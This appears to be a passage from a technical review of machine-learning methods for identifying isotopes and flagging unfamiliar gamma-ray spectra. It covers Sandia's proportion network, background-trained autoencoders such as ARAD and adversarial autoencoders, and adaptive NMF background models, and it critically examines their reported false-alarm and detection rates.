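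The software flags a new spectrum if its reconstruction error is above the curve at its SNR. Each group has about 6,700 spectra, so about 67 determine its cutoff. Chance alone would make a group's false-alarm rate vary only between roughly 0.9% and 1.1%.

The curve is reliable only within the range of SNRs used to fit it. The simulated SNRs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 100, so the lowest and highest of the 15 points are at about 5.5 and 91. Beyond those points, the spline in Sandia's current code extends its last cubic piece, which can bend sharply up or down. Two of Van Omen and Morrow's 16 laboratory measurements of listed isotopes had SNRs outside the simulated range, at 4 and 194.

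### Results on sodium iodide spectra

The network trained on the 900,000 simulated 60-second spectra described earlier. About 678,000 of them had three isotopes that each supplied more than 10% of the source counts, and only about 15,000 had one such isotope. The network, which had never trained on a measured spectrum, still identified the dominant isotope in all 16 laboratory measurements of single sources, which covered americium-241, barium-133, cobalt-60 and uranium-232.

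The network also consistently reported an isotope that was absent from the barium-133 measurements, because that isotope's template is similar in shape to barium-133's. The reconstruction check is unlikely to catch this mistake.

For mixtures, Van Omen and Morrow measured a mean absolute error (the average difference between the true and estimated proportions) of 0.035 on simulated spectra and 0.07 on spectra built from laboratory measurements. If the average covers all six outputs, an error of 0.07 adds up to 0.42 per spectrum. That total includes each misassigned count twice, as an excess for one isotope and a shortfall for another, so the network would have assigned about 21% of the source counts to the wrong isotope. Most of the test spectra had a low SNR, and the error fell as SNR rose, levelling off at an SNR of about 50.

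They tested the flag by mixing the four measured isotopes with an unlisted one. In one test, the unlisted isotope was bismuth-207 or caesium-137, both measured in the laboratory. At an SNR of 50, the software flagged nearly every spectrum in which the unlisted isotope supplied more than half the source counts.

The other test used simulated potassium-40, radium-226, thorium-232 or cosmic radiation as the unlisted source. The miss rate reached zero only when the SNR was above 80 and the unlisted source supplied more than 70% of the source counts. The spectra of these unlisted sources resemble nearly all the listed templates, so the network can reconstruct much of each spectrum from the wrong isotopes. Naturally radioactive cargo could create such a case, because counts from its extra potassium or thorium would remain after the software subtracts the usual background.

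The report's conclusion describes the bismuth and caesium result as a 0% "FPR", or false-positive rate, for shares above 50% and SNRs of 50 or more. The results section gives the miss rate instead. Only the miss rate makes sense here, because every spectrum in that test contains an unlisted isotope, so no flag could be a false alarm. Readers who take the conclusion literally would think the method had been shown never to flag a familiar spectrum under these conditions.

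The flag worked best under conditions that few test spectra met. The settings that Van Omen and Morrow list for generating the mixtures imply that the unlisted isotope supplied more than half the source counts in about 6% of spectra. About 23% of spectra had an SNR above 50. Both conditions held in about 1.4% of the bismuth and caesium spectra, and the stricter conditions for natural sources held in less than 0.1% of the others. Some spectra that did not meet these conditions would also have triggered the flag, but the report gives no overall miss rate.

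### How many counts does an SNR of 50 require?

With the study's simulated background of 300 counts per second, the requirement depends on live time as follows.

| | 60 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Background counts | 18,000 | 300 |
| Source counts at SNR 50 | 6,708 | 866 |
| Source counts per second | 112 | 866 |
| Counts from an unlisted isotope with a 50% share | 3,354 | 433 |

To reach the same SNR in one second instead of 60, a source has to produce counts 7.7 times as fast. At the laboratory's measured background of 421 counts per second, the requirement rises to about 7,950 source counts in 60 seconds or 1,030 in one second.

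These shares exclude background, so in the 60-second case, an unlisted isotope that supplies half the source counts supplies only about 14% of all recorded counts. For the natural sources, an SNR of 80 and a share of 70% correspond to about 7,500 extra counts in 60 seconds, or 125 per second. The natural source would have to raise the total background by more than 40% before the flag became dependable.

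Even if a one-second spectrum does reach an SNR of 50, the 60-second cutoff does not suit it. Suppose that source and background counts both spread evenly over K channels, and that the software knows the average background and the proportions exactly. For small fluctuations, the divergence caused by noise alone is about

JSD ≈ (K/8)(1/S + 1/SNR²)

where S is the number of source counts. With 256 channels and an SNR of 50, this gives 0.018 for the 60-second spectrum and 0.050 for the one-second spectrum. The familiar one-second spectrum has nearly three times the error, but the software would hold it to the same cutoff and would probably flag it.

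Training on a range of live times wouldn't fully solve this, because a single curve against SNR would be too strict for short measurements and too loose for long ones. A developer could instead fit a separate curve for each live time, or let the cutoff depend on both source counts and SNR.

### Does the 1% false-alarm rate hold for real measurements?

Van Omen and Morrow set the false-alarm rate on simulated spectra and do not report one for measured spectra. They do compare the reconstruction errors of simulated and measurement-based spectra, and find that the two distributions peak at slightly different values, which they describe as being on the same scale.

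A small shift in the errors can greatly increase the false-alarm rate when the cutoff lies in the tail of their distribution. Suppose the errors at a given SNR are normally distributed, so that a cutoff set for a 1% false-alarm rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors on real spectra average half a standard deviation higher, the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%, and if they average one standard deviation higher, it rises to 9.2%. The actual distribution may have a different shape, but a shift too small to noticeably affect the proportion estimates could still multiply the number of false alarms.

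The measurement-based spectra were also easier to analyze than field measurements. Van Omen and Morrow took the strongest measurement of each of the four isotopes, subtracted the background and used the result as a template. They then mixed these templates and added simulated noise to generate 100,000 spectra, because measuring so many mixtures with known proportions would have cost too much. The test includes spectral shapes from a real detector, but only one per isotope, so it does not show how much the errors vary with the surroundings or from day to day.

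Before making the templates, they also adjusted the energy scale of the measurements by hand until the peaks lined up with the simulated ones, and removed the four lowest channels, which contained only X-ray noise. Nobody makes such adjustments for each spectrum during live monitoring, so calibration drift could cause the network to flag spectra of listed isotopes.

The simulated spectra used to set the cutoff also had a narrow range of backgrounds. Their backgrounds were five mixtures of the same four components, drawn from the mixtures in the training set, all at 300 counts per second. Van Omen and Morrow also used these spectra to choose the network's size and β and to measure the proportion error of 0.035, so that figure may be slightly optimistic, even for simulated data.

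The software needs the background rate to calculate SNR. Instead of measuring the rate, the version of the method in PyRIID, Sandia's open-source Python package, uses one that the user supplies, with a default of 300 counts per second. It multiplies this rate by the live time to estimate the background counts. If the input includes background, the program subtracts this estimate from the total and treats the remainder as source counts.

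At the laboratory's 421 counts per second, a 60-second spectrum containing no source has about 25,260 counts. With the default setting, the program would attribute 7,260 of them to a source and calculate an SNR of 54. It would then apply a cutoff meant for strong, clean signals to a background-only spectrum. If the true background rate were 250 counts per second, the SNR would be about −22, where the curve has no meaning.

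Subtracting a measured background first reduces the problem. Assuming a rate of 300 instead of 421 then inflates the SNR by 18%, so the program treats a spectrum with an SNR of 50 as if it had an SNR of 59 and applies a cutoff that is still somewhat too strict. Users can avoid both errors by supplying the current local background rate, which a fixed monitor can measure continuously but a moving search team may not know.

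### Thirty-seven isotopes and unfamiliar proportions

The same group applied the method to a much longer list of isotopes in germanium spectra. In *Multilabel proportion prediction and out-of-distribution detection on gamma spectra* (2024), Van Omen, Morrow and colleagues trained a network to estimate the proportions of 37 isotopes at once, using simulated spectra of short-lived fission products from spent nuclear fuel. They then used it to analyze spectra measured at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a task experts usually do themselves. Sandia National Laboratories' *sandialabs/BALDR-Study-07.04* (2024) contains the study's code, data and best models.

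A germanium detector's narrow peaks make it easier to detect an isotope that is missing from the network's list, but each template added to the list makes it easier for a mixture of listed isotopes to match the missing isotope's spectrum.

A whole-spectrum reconstruction error can also miss isotopes that contribute very little. *Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* describes the same problem for estimating proportions from whole spectra, which becomes hard when some isotopes are several orders of magnitude weaker than the strongest. If an unlisted isotope supplies 0.1% of the counts, all in channels that would otherwise be empty, leaving it out of the reconstruction changes the divergence by only about 0.00035, although an analyst might see its peaks clearly. Van Omen and Morrow suggest comparing the spectrum and its reconstruction region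 by region as an improvement, which would help here.

The fission-product study reports that the method can also flag new proportions of listed isotopes. This is surprising because a dictionary that contains all the right templates can rebuild any mixture of them, so a subspace fit would leave only noise in the residual. The abstract does not describe the mechanism, but the likely explanation is how the network reconstructs the spectrum.

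Suppose a dictionary has two templates that share no channels, and the first isotope made up between 40% and 60% of every training spectrum. In a new spectrum, it makes up 90%. A subspace fit finds the proportions of 90% and 10% with zero error. A network trained only on proportions up to 60% might return 60% and 40%. Its reconstruction then differs from the spectrum by a divergence of 0.063, which could exceed the cutoff even though the dictionary's templates can reproduce the spectrum exactly.

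If the network generalizes well and returns 90% and 10%, the error is again zero and the method does not flag the spectrum. Missing it does little harm because the answer is correct. For templates this distinct, the reconstruction error rises when the proportions are wrong, not simply because the spectrum is new. With similar templates, the network could get new proportions badly wrong and still reconstruct the spectrum well.

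Flagging unusual mixtures even when the network estimates them correctly requires a different test. The software could compare the estimated proportions with those in the training set, for example with a Mahalanobis distance. It could also run a subspace fit alongside the network. A good subspace fit with a poor network reconstruction would suggest unfamiliar proportions, while poor results from both would suggest a missing or altered template.

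### PyRIID and later work

Sandia National Laboratories' *PyRIID* lets other groups train this kind of network on their own lists of isotopes. The program produces the proportions, the reconstruction error and a yes-or-no flag for each spectrum. Its default settings differ from those of the sodium iodide study:

| Setting | Sodium iodide study | PyRIID default |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Reconstruction error | Jensen-Shannon | Sum of squared differences |
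| Intended false-alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Spectra used to set the cutoff | Separate simulated set | Training set |

A user who keeps the defaults should therefore not expect the study's error rates. At one spectrum per second, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 180 false alarms an hour. Setting the cutoff on the training spectra could raise the rate further if the network rebuilds them better than new ones, but the effect should be small when the training set is large.

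Sandia's list of publications related to PyRIID ends in 2024, and no later study seems to have measured the flag's false-alarm rate in the field. The closest later method, the package from Rädle and colleagues, fits the templates directly, so it needs no β, a network's estimation mistakes cannot inflate its reconstruction error, and it should not flag listed isotopes in new proportions.

Adapting the network with unlabelled measurements, as Lalor and colleagues did with theirs, might make the Sandia method more dependable by improving the proportions in ŷ. But the reconstruction also depends on the templates in D, which this adaptation leaves unchanged. If the simulated templates are slightly wrong, they will cause a reconstruction error even when the proportions are perfect. A developer would also have to correct the templates, perhaps by replacing them with long measurements from the detector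 in use, and then set the cutoff again.

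## How well do autoencoders trained on background detect unfamiliar spectra?

Unlike the template fits and Sandia's proportion network, an autoencoder does not need a list of isotopes. It is a neural network that compresses a spectrum into a few numbers and rebuilds the spectrum from them. If a developer trains it only on background, it should rebuild background well and most sources badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a source is present. Background is also easy to collect, since nobody has to handle radioactive material to record it.

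### From spectrum to latent layer and back

Bilton and colleagues (2021) use a simple autoencoder. Its input is a one-second spectrum with 128 channels from a simulated sodium iodide detector.

1. The encoder reduces the 128 counts to seven numbers, then three, then two. Each step takes weighted sums of the previous numbers and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU.
2. The last two numbers form the latent layer, which is all that the network keeps of the spectrum.
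3. The decoder expands the two numbers to three, then seven, then an expected count for each of the 128 channels.
4. The software calculates the Poisson deviance between the measured and rebuilt spectra and raises an alarm if it exceeds a cutoff.

The network has only about 2,000 weights and compresses each spectrum to two latent numbers. Two numbers cannot capture the random fluctuations in 128 channels, so the decoder outputs a smooth curve close to the average spectrum. For familiar spectra, most of the remaining error is counting noise, and the cutoff depends on the number of counts, as it does for a template fit.

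Across 17 isotopes, with a false-alarm rate of one per eight hours, the autoencoder improved the minimum detectable source strength by an average of 12% over NMF and 23% over principal component analysis. The comparison with NMF is fairer because NMF used the same deviance score as the autoencoder. Principal component analysis used a different score, which probably explains much of the larger gap. The autoencoder was also faster, taking 0.02 milliseconds per spectrum compared with 0.37 for NMF.

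However, the simulated background was rather easy to model. A single NMF component described it well enough, whereas real data often need more, and the simulation left out radon after rain and drift in the energy scale. The 12% advantage may therefore not hold on a real street.

### Background alarms and out-of-distribution flags

An autoencoder trained on background detects spectra that differ from background, so its alarm does not show whether a classifier was trained on the source. The software needs a second test, such as how well the spectrum fits the classifier's templates, to decide whether to trust the classifier. Together, the two results narrow down the possible causes of the alarm.

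| Background autoencoder | Fit to classifier's templates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Good | Ordinary background |
| Alarm | Good | A listed source |
| Alarm | Poor | An unlisted isotope, or a listed one with an altered spectrum |
| No alarm | Poor | Background or drift that only the autoencoder's training covered |

Requiring both tests to flag a spectrum before reporting an unknown isotope reduces false alarms. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, independent tests would both flag 0.01% of familiar spectra. The actual combined rate is higher than that because the tests use the same counts, so a single chance fluctuation can trigger both. The developer has to measure this rate by running the tests together on familiar spectra. Requiring both tests also increases misses. If each test catches 80% of weak unlisted sources, the pair catches between 60% and 80%.

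A developer could instead train the autoencoder on the classifier's own training spectra and use its reconstruction error as an out-of-distribution score. Lonsway, Truax and colleagues (2026) did something similar at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In *Dense Autoencoders, Clustering Techniques, and Semi-Supervised Learning for HPGe Gamma-Spectra*, they trained autoencoders on unlabelled germanium spectra and grouped the spectra by their latent numbers. Another model predicted 65 isotope labels from those numbers with an average F1 score of 0.85, where 1 would mean no missed isotopes and no false ones. They used the groups to organize and label spectra, not to flag unfamiliar ones. But the result suggests that the latent numbers retain much of the isotopic information, so a spectrum far from every group might deserve a flag.

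Training an encoder only on background does not teach it to retain the features that distinguish cobalt from caesium. *Module riid.models.neural_nets.arad*, part of Sandia's PyRIID code, lets users attach a second network to a background autoencoder's latent layer for any prediction task. If that task is identifying isotopes, the encoder may already have discarded the information the second network needs.

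### ARAD

The best-known autoencoder for this purpose is the Autoencoder Radiation Anomaly Detection model, or ARAD. Ghawaly (2020) developed it in the dissertation *A Datacentric Algorithm for Gamma-ray Radiation Anomaly Detection in Unknown Background Environments* for places where rain and different building materials keep changing the background. *Characterization of the Autoencoder Radiation Anomaly Detection (ARAD) model* (2022) tested it on sodium iodide spectra recorded outside a research reactor and a radiochemical facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and on simulated data from a detector moving through city streets. The paper reports that ARAD could detect sources despite radon washed down by rain.

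Sandia's re-implementation, which may differ from the original in places, takes spectra with 128 channels. Five convolutional layers each apply eight small filters and then keep the larger of every two neighbouring values, which halves the length each time. This leaves four positions with eight values each, and the encoder compresses these 32 values into a latent layer of eight numbers by default. The decoder reverses the process. Training minimizes the Jensen-Shannon distance between the input and the reconstruction, and the same distance is the anomaly score.

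Because this score ignores the total count, a higher count alone does not increase it, whether the cause is rain or a source. A single cutoff also works poorly across places with low and high count rates, because familiar spectra with fewer counts have larger distances. With 128 channels, the earlier approximation gives familiar spectra an average distance of about 0.18 at 500 counts and 0.10 at 1,500.

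Ghawaly, Archer and Hall, in *An Unsupervised Radiation Anomaly Detection Algorithm Using a Deep Neural Autoencoder*, describe an early autoencoder algorithm that can keep learning after deployment because it needs no labels. This would help it follow seasonal changes, but it could also learn spectra that should remain unfamiliar. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) warns that an autoencoder may learn instrument faults that are common in its training spectra. An autoencoder in a fixed radiation detector near a hospital could likewise learn to treat technetium-99m as background.

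### An adversary for the latent layer

An ordinary autoencoder can arrange background spectra in its latent layer in any way that helps reconstruction. Sayre, Bjorndahl and colleagues (2026), in *Low cost, mobile radiation anomaly detection with deep adversarial auto encoders*, which appeared online in November 2025, add a second goal. Their encoder compresses a five-second spectrum with 4,096 channels into 32 numbers. Another network, the discriminator, receives either those numbers or 32 random draws from a normal distribution, and learns to tell which it has received. The encoder learns to make them indistinguishable while minimizing

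α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

The adversarial loss is high when the discriminator identifies the encoded spectra. The best α in the search was 0.98. After training, background spectra should form a round cloud in the latent layer, and the spectrum of a source should fall outside it. The software uses the discriminator's output as the probability of an anomaly and reports the reconstruction error separately.

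This design makes the usual cutoff of 0.5 a poor choice. If the encoder succeeds completely, the discriminator does no better than chance, and its output is about 0.5 for every background spectrum. The discriminator also never trains on a source, so its training doesn't determine its output far from the cloud.

A detector with a loose cutoff can seem more sensitive than it is, as an earlier version of the method shows. *Radiation Anomaly Detection Using an Adversarial Autoencoder* (Sayre, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compared that version with six classifiers trained to separate cobalt-60 from background. On the weakest manganese-54 signal, which none of the models had trained on, the autoencoder detected 40% of the spectra and the best classifier detected 15%. But the autoencoder also raised an alarm on 12% of background spectra, or about 89 an hour, while the classifiers did so on 1% or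 less.

### Results against other methods

For the later study, Sayre and colleagues used three datasets: small calibration sources measured with their own caesium iodide detector, stronger sources at an outdoor site in Texas, and the simulated street data that the ARAD researchers had used.

The researchers first compared the methods on caesium-137, with each set to a false-alarm rate of 1.5% per spectrum, or about 11 false alarms an hour. The competing methods included an isolation forest, which scores a spectrum by how few random splits separate it from the others, and GANomaly, an image method that the researchers adapted to spectra. The table gives the AUROC with background from Dallas alone and with the outdoor site added.

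| Method | Dallas | Both sites |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.914 | 0.899 |
| Isolation forest | 0.831 | 0.701 |
| GANomaly | 0.764 | 0.880 |

The isolation forest had the higher accuracy on Dallas background, 93% against 90%, so the ranking depends on the measure. Accuracy is hard to interpret here, though, because two other methods scored 80% with an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Sayre and colleagues describe their data as half background and half caesium-137, so guessing should give an accuracy of about 50%. They also chose their network's settings using the laboratory sources, including caesium, so the isotope in the test helped shape the network's design even though the network was trained only on background.

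The comparison with ARAD is more demanding. A simulated detector moves past a source, and a detection counts if any spectrum within a 30-second window around the closest approach triggers the alarm. Each window contains about six spectra, so a false alarm can be counted as a detection. The last column estimates how often a window with no source would trigger the alarm, assuming false alarms are independent.

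| Model and cutoff | False alarms per hour | Technetium-99m | Iodine-131 | Cobalt-60 | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 197.3 | 96.3% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 85% |
| Adversarial, 0.7 | 13.5 | 63.1% | 43.8% | 35.6% | 11% |
| Adversarial, 0.841 | 0.483 | 40.0% | 19.4% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| ARAD | 0.5 | 26.8% | 18.9% | 13.0% | 0.4% |

So the impressive figures in the first row are little better than chance. Both models miss most of the sources, many of which are deliberately weak, when limited to about one false alarm every two hours. Even that rate is four times the limit that Bilton and colleagues used. The adversarial model does better on technetium and worse on cobalt. The percentages are consistent with about 160 passes per source, which would give a statistical uncertainty of two to four percentage points, so the models are tied on iodine and the cobalt difference could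 be chance.

In the field test, the team carried the detector around strong sources, including caesium-137. The software produced a new result every second from the latest five seconds of data. The discriminator's output rose and fell abruptly as the team approached the sources and moved away, while the reconstruction error changed more gradually. The original model, trained only on Dallas background, raised false alarms on the test site's background. Adding background from the site to the training data greatly reduced the false alarms.

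The field test confirms that the software works in real time, but provides little evidence that it can detect unfamiliar spectral shapes. Sayre and colleagues found that their latent layer depends heavily on the total number of counts, and a simple counter would probably also have responded to sources this strong.

### Can an autoencoder rebuild something it has never seen?

The method assumes that a network trained on background will reconstruct anything else poorly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this assumption is false for linear autoencoders, which have no nonlinear step such as ReLU. When trained optimally, these networks behave like principal component analysis and perfectly reconstruct every input on a flat surface through the training data. Because that surface extends without limit, an input can be arbitrarily far from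 the training data and still have zero reconstruction error.

An invented example shows what this means for a spectrum. Suppose every training background mixes two components, with the second supplying 20% to 40% of the counts. A linear autoencoder needs one latent number, t, for the second component's share, and it rebuilds any spectrum of the form

component 1 + t × (component 2 − component 1)

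The new spectrum below has t = 3. The table gives percentages of counts, without noise.

| Energy | Component 1 | Component 2 | New spectrum | Linear autoencoder | Non-negative fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300 keV | 60 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 41 |
| 300–700 keV | 25 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 700–1,200 keV | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Above 1,200 keV | 5 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 16 |

No training spectrum had more than 11% of its counts above 1,200 keV. The new one has 50%, yet the autoencoder rebuilds it exactly.

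ReLU networks can fail in the same way. Beyond the edge of the training data, no further units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear. Bouman and Heskes found this in small two-dimensional examples. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, extrapolated less but still reconstructed some points between two clusters of training data.

They also trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They decoded points from its latent layer and found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. Whether a network failed in this way depended on its random starting weights and the choice of digits, and the failure could disappear after one round of training and return after the next.

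This problem is probably less serious for the gamma spectra of ordinary industrial and medical sources. The researchers deliberately searched for these images, whereas physics fixes the peaks in a source's spectrum. In the invented example, if a caesium-137 peak added counts only between 300 and 700 keV, the autoencoder could reproduce only about 7% of that change, measured by its squared size. Bilton and colleagues' results support this, because their autoencoder could detect all 17 isotopes once the sources were strong enough. The problem is more serious for natural sources, whose spectra can look like exaggerated background.

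Autoencoders can also reconstruct unfamiliar spectra with low error because the spectra are simple. *Machine Learning in the Search for New Fundamental Physics* (2021), a review of methods in particle physics, notes that autoencoders may reconstruct simple outliers better than ordinary background. Counting noise has a similar effect on a score like ARAD's. If a natural source triples the counts but changes the spectrum's shape only slightly, the resulting spectrum can score lower than an ordinary one from a quiet street because it has less noise relative to its counts.

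Bouman and Heskes recommend that developers search each trained network for unfamiliar inputs that it reconstructs well. Developers can check a grid of points if the network has two latent numbers, but they need an optimization program for larger latent layers. Neither Bilton and colleagues nor Sayre and colleagues report such a search, so their detection rates don't show whether their networks reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well.

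### Narrower layers, latent distances and physical templates

One remedy is to narrow the latent layer so that the network can extrapolate in fewer directions. With 128 channels, a linear autoencoder with eight latent numbers can reproduce on average 6% of the squared size of a random change in a spectrum's shape, and one with two can reproduce less than 2%. But the network can still extrapolate in the remaining directions, and the digit network failed even with only two latent numbers. If the layer is too narrow, the network also reconstructs real background poorly when rain or new surroundings change the spectrum's shape.

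Checking the latent numbers themselves is more promising. The unfamiliar spectrum in the table has no reconstruction error, but its t of 3 is far outside the training range of 0.2 to 0.4. Conversely, a new peak might leave t almost unchanged while producing a large error. Bouman and Heskes warn that latent distances alone do not always work, because many different inputs share the same latent numbers. Using both scores largely answers that objection. For a new spectrum x, a training spectrum xᵢ and their reconstructions x̂ and x̂ᵢ,

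‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ‖x − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x̂ᵢ‖ + ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖

The first and last terms on the right are reconstruction errors. The middle term is small if the two spectra have similar latent numbers and the decoder does not change sharply between them. If all three terms are small, the new spectrum resembles one from the training set.

The comparison has to be with actual training spectra, however. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, Bouman and Heskes found an anomaly that the network reconstructed well. It lay in the border region between the two digits, where comparison with a broad bell curve could make it look ordinary. Sayre and colleagues' discriminator compares spectra with such a curve, and their detection results use its output without the reconstruction error. Adding the error would account for peaks that the encoder ignores, but the cutoffs would have to be stricter to keep the same false-alarm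 rate.

A third approach replaces the unconstrained decoder with physical templates whose contributions cannot be negative. The autoencoder in the example rebuilt the new spectrum by adding three parts of component 2 and subtracting two parts of component 1. A non-negative fit cannot subtract, so it puts only 16% of the counts above 1,200 keV and leaves a large residual. The templates need not be simulated. *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors* shows that NMF can learn to separate the steady background from radon decay products brought down by rain. Van Omen and Morrow's network has this kind of decoder, but its templates represent sources instead of background.

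Physical templates also make alarms easier to explain. Bilton and colleagues point out that an operator can interpret an excess of counts matching a caesium template, but has to take a neural network's decision on trust. Templates are less flexible, however, which may be why their autoencoder did slightly better than NMF. Each template's contribution also still needs to be checked, because a spectrum made entirely of component 2 would fit perfectly, although that component never supplied more than 40% of the counts in training.

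## What happens when the background itself is unfamiliar?

A background model, whether an autoencoder or a set of NMF components, covers only the conditions in its training data. Rain or a new street can push a harmless spectrum outside that range. Flagging it is technically correct, but sends an operator to look for a source that isn't there. The next spectrum will probably raise the same alarm, because the conditions haven't changed.

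### Why false alarms come in runs

Uranium in soil and rock produces radon-222, a gas that rises into the air and decays into lead-214 and bismuth-214. Raindrops collect most of these isotopes inside the cloud and carry them to the ground, according to *Full Spectrum Modeling of In Situ Gamma-ray Detector Measurements* (Bandstra, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025). There the isotopes emit gamma rays at 295, 352 and 609 keV, among other energies.

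The extra radiation outlasts the rain. Lead-214 has a half-life of 27 minutes and decays into bismuth-214, which has a half-life of 20 minutes. If the two have equal activity when the rain stops, about 1% of the lead activity and 3% of the bismuth activity remain after three hours. Aerial survey teams are usually advised to wait at least that long.

The spectrum also changes shape as the isotopes decay. According to *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors*, the ratio of bismuth to lead activity rises from 1 in the cloud to nearly 4 after several hours. Radium-226 decays into the same two isotopes, and they produce most of the gamma rays from a radium source, so software with a radium template can easily mistake rain for radium.

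The background changes faster when the detector is moving. Building materials differ in their potassium, uranium and thorium content, tall buildings block cosmic rays, and passing vehicles block radiation from the road. Bandstra and colleagues put the timescale of these changes at about one second.

Even a slight mismatch can cause many false alarms. The one-template threshold of 15.8, set for one false alarm in eight hours, is 3.98 standard deviations above the average fitted source signal. If a change in background raises that average by one standard deviation, false alarms increase to about five an hour, and a rise of two standard deviations increases them to 86 an hour.

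### Earlier work on fixed detectors

Researchers first studied the problem in stationary detectors. In *Rain-Induced Increase in Background Radiation Detected by Radiation Portal Monitors*, Livesay, Blessinger and colleagues describe a test bed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for studying the steady and temporary backgrounds that portals record.

In 2023, *Background and Anomaly Learning Methods for Static Gamma-ray Detectors* introduced a way for each detector to learn its own background. The software keeps two running averages of the count rate, one over about two hours and the other over about 30 seconds. It then sorts each new spectrum by comparing its count rate with both:

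- If the rate is normal by both averages, the spectrum is ordinary background.
- If the rate is high only against the two-hour average, the rise has been gradual, which suggests rain.
- If the rate is high against both, the rise has been sudden, which suggests a passing source.

When the software updates an average, it leaves out readings more than two or three standard deviations away, so a source cannot easily raise the level that the software treats as background. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, a limit of two standard deviations also leaves out 4.6% of ordinary readings, and a limit of three leaves out 0.3%.

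A rain gauge helps, but its readings don't always match changes in the count rate. During a 39-hour test in Chicago, the gauge recorded about three hours of rain with no rise in the count rate, and later the count rate rose when the gauge recorded little rain. Radon can also build up near the ground without rain, when a layer of warm air traps cooler air beneath it. The software therefore needs other signs of radon as well.

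The Chicago system retrains its background model only when the fit gets significantly worse. If retraining does not help, the system adds a component to the model, and if that fails too, a person may have to investigate. *Background Adaptive Radiation Detection (BARD)* (Abgrall, Aversano and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated method for learning the background from scratch at the site.

Sorting by count rate works because a fixed detector's background usually changes slowly. But when the detector is in a vehicle, passing a granite building can raise the count rate as suddenly as passing a source.

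### How Adaptive NMF updates its background

Jones and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory designed Adaptive NMF for moving detectors. It repeats three steps:

1. Apply the likelihood-ratio test to each new spectrum, using the current background components and every source template.
2. If there is no alarm, add the spectrum to a buffer that holds the latest hour of such spectra, or 3,600 at one per second.
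3. Every ten minutes, learn a new set of background components from the buffer.

Retraining takes about 20 seconds and runs in parallel with detection. The old model analyzes the spectra that arrive during retraining, about 3% of the total, which caused no noticeable loss of accuracy or sensitivity.

The software trains models with different numbers of components and chooses between them by the Akaike information criterion:

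AIC = 2p + 2L

Here p is the number of fitted parameters and L is the loss, and the software chooses the model with the lowest AIC. With 3,600 spectra of 129 channels, each additional component adds about 3,700 parameters, counting every entry in the two NMF tables. To lower the AIC, it must therefore reduce the total deviance by more than about 7,500, or roughly two per spectrum. Three components are usually enough for a large sodium iodide detector on the move. Spectra from a parked detector vary less, so the software chooses a simpler model.

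The loop can fail to adapt when the background changes abruptly. Spectra that raise alarms do not enter the buffer, so if the new background triggers an alarm every second, the software never learns from it and the alarms continue.

### Testing the background model itself

This can happen when a vehicle has been parked for more than an hour and then drives off. By then, the buffer contains only spectra from the parking place, and the simple model trained on them cannot describe the changing street. To deal with this, Jones and colleagues keep earlier background models in memory. For each spectrum, the software compares the current model, which has k components, with the most recent one that has k + 1:

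ℓ = D(k components) − D(k + 1 components)

where D is the deviance of the fit. If this improvement is larger than the improvement from any source template, the software switches to the more complex background and tests again.

Suppose that, as the vehicle sets off, adding a caesium-137 template reduces the deviance by 30, while switching to an older background model with one more component reduces it by 45. The software adopts the older model. Adding caesium to that model might then reduce the deviance by only 3, in which case the software would raise no alarm. If the caesium template had reduced the deviance more than the older model did, the software would have kept its current background and raised a caesium alarm.

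This out-of-distribution test checks whether the background model's current components can describe a spectrum. In one recording, where the detector stood still for about an hour and then moved off, the software raised far fewer false alarms with the test than without it.

The check works only for backgrounds that an earlier model describes, so it offers little help on a first visit to a very different place. The older model's extra component might also fit part of a real source's spectrum, and then the switch would hide the source.

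### Keeping weak sources out of the buffer

As a vehicle approaches a source, the first few spectra may contain too few source counts to raise an alarm. If these spectra entered the buffer, the next background model could include part of the source's signature and become less sensitive to it. Jones and colleagues therefore exclude spectra recorded within a window of time around each alarm.

The window starts with the spectrum that triggered the alarm. The software extends the window forwards and backwards, adding up the spectra and recalculating the alarm metric, and stops when the metric falls below a second, lower threshold. Users set this threshold as a fraction of the alarm threshold.

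Suppose a source appears for only one second and gives a metric of 40. Each extra second adds background but no source counts, so the metric for a window of T seconds is roughly 40/T. If the lower threshold is 10.8, half the alarm threshold of 21.6, the metric falls below it when the window reaches four seconds. A source that stays in view longer produces a longer window. In simulated encounters, the windows excluded several spectra that contained source counts but had not raised an alarm.

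The windows protect the buffer only when at least one spectrum raises an alarm. Jones and colleagues considered excluding every spectrum above a lower threshold, even with no alarm nearby. They decided against it because it could remove the most variable background spectra, which the model needs in order to learn how the background changes.

### Does adapting improve detection?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on the simulated city data from the RADAI project. They compared it with fixed NMF, trained once on ten hours of background, and with NSCRAD, which compares ratios of counts between broad energy windows and also updates its background. The table gives the SNR, defined as S/√(S+B), at which each method had a 50% chance of detecting a source with a false alarm rate of one per hour.

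| Method | Cobalt-60 | Americium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive NMF | 3.53 | 5.47 |
| Fixed NMF | 4.62 | 7.70 |
| NSCRAD | 7.85 | 9.00 |

In a spectrum with 300 background counts, the cobalt figures correspond to about 68, 91 and 170 source counts. Adaptive NMF also detected more sources than the other methods across all 21 simulated types, with false alarms limited to one every eight hours.

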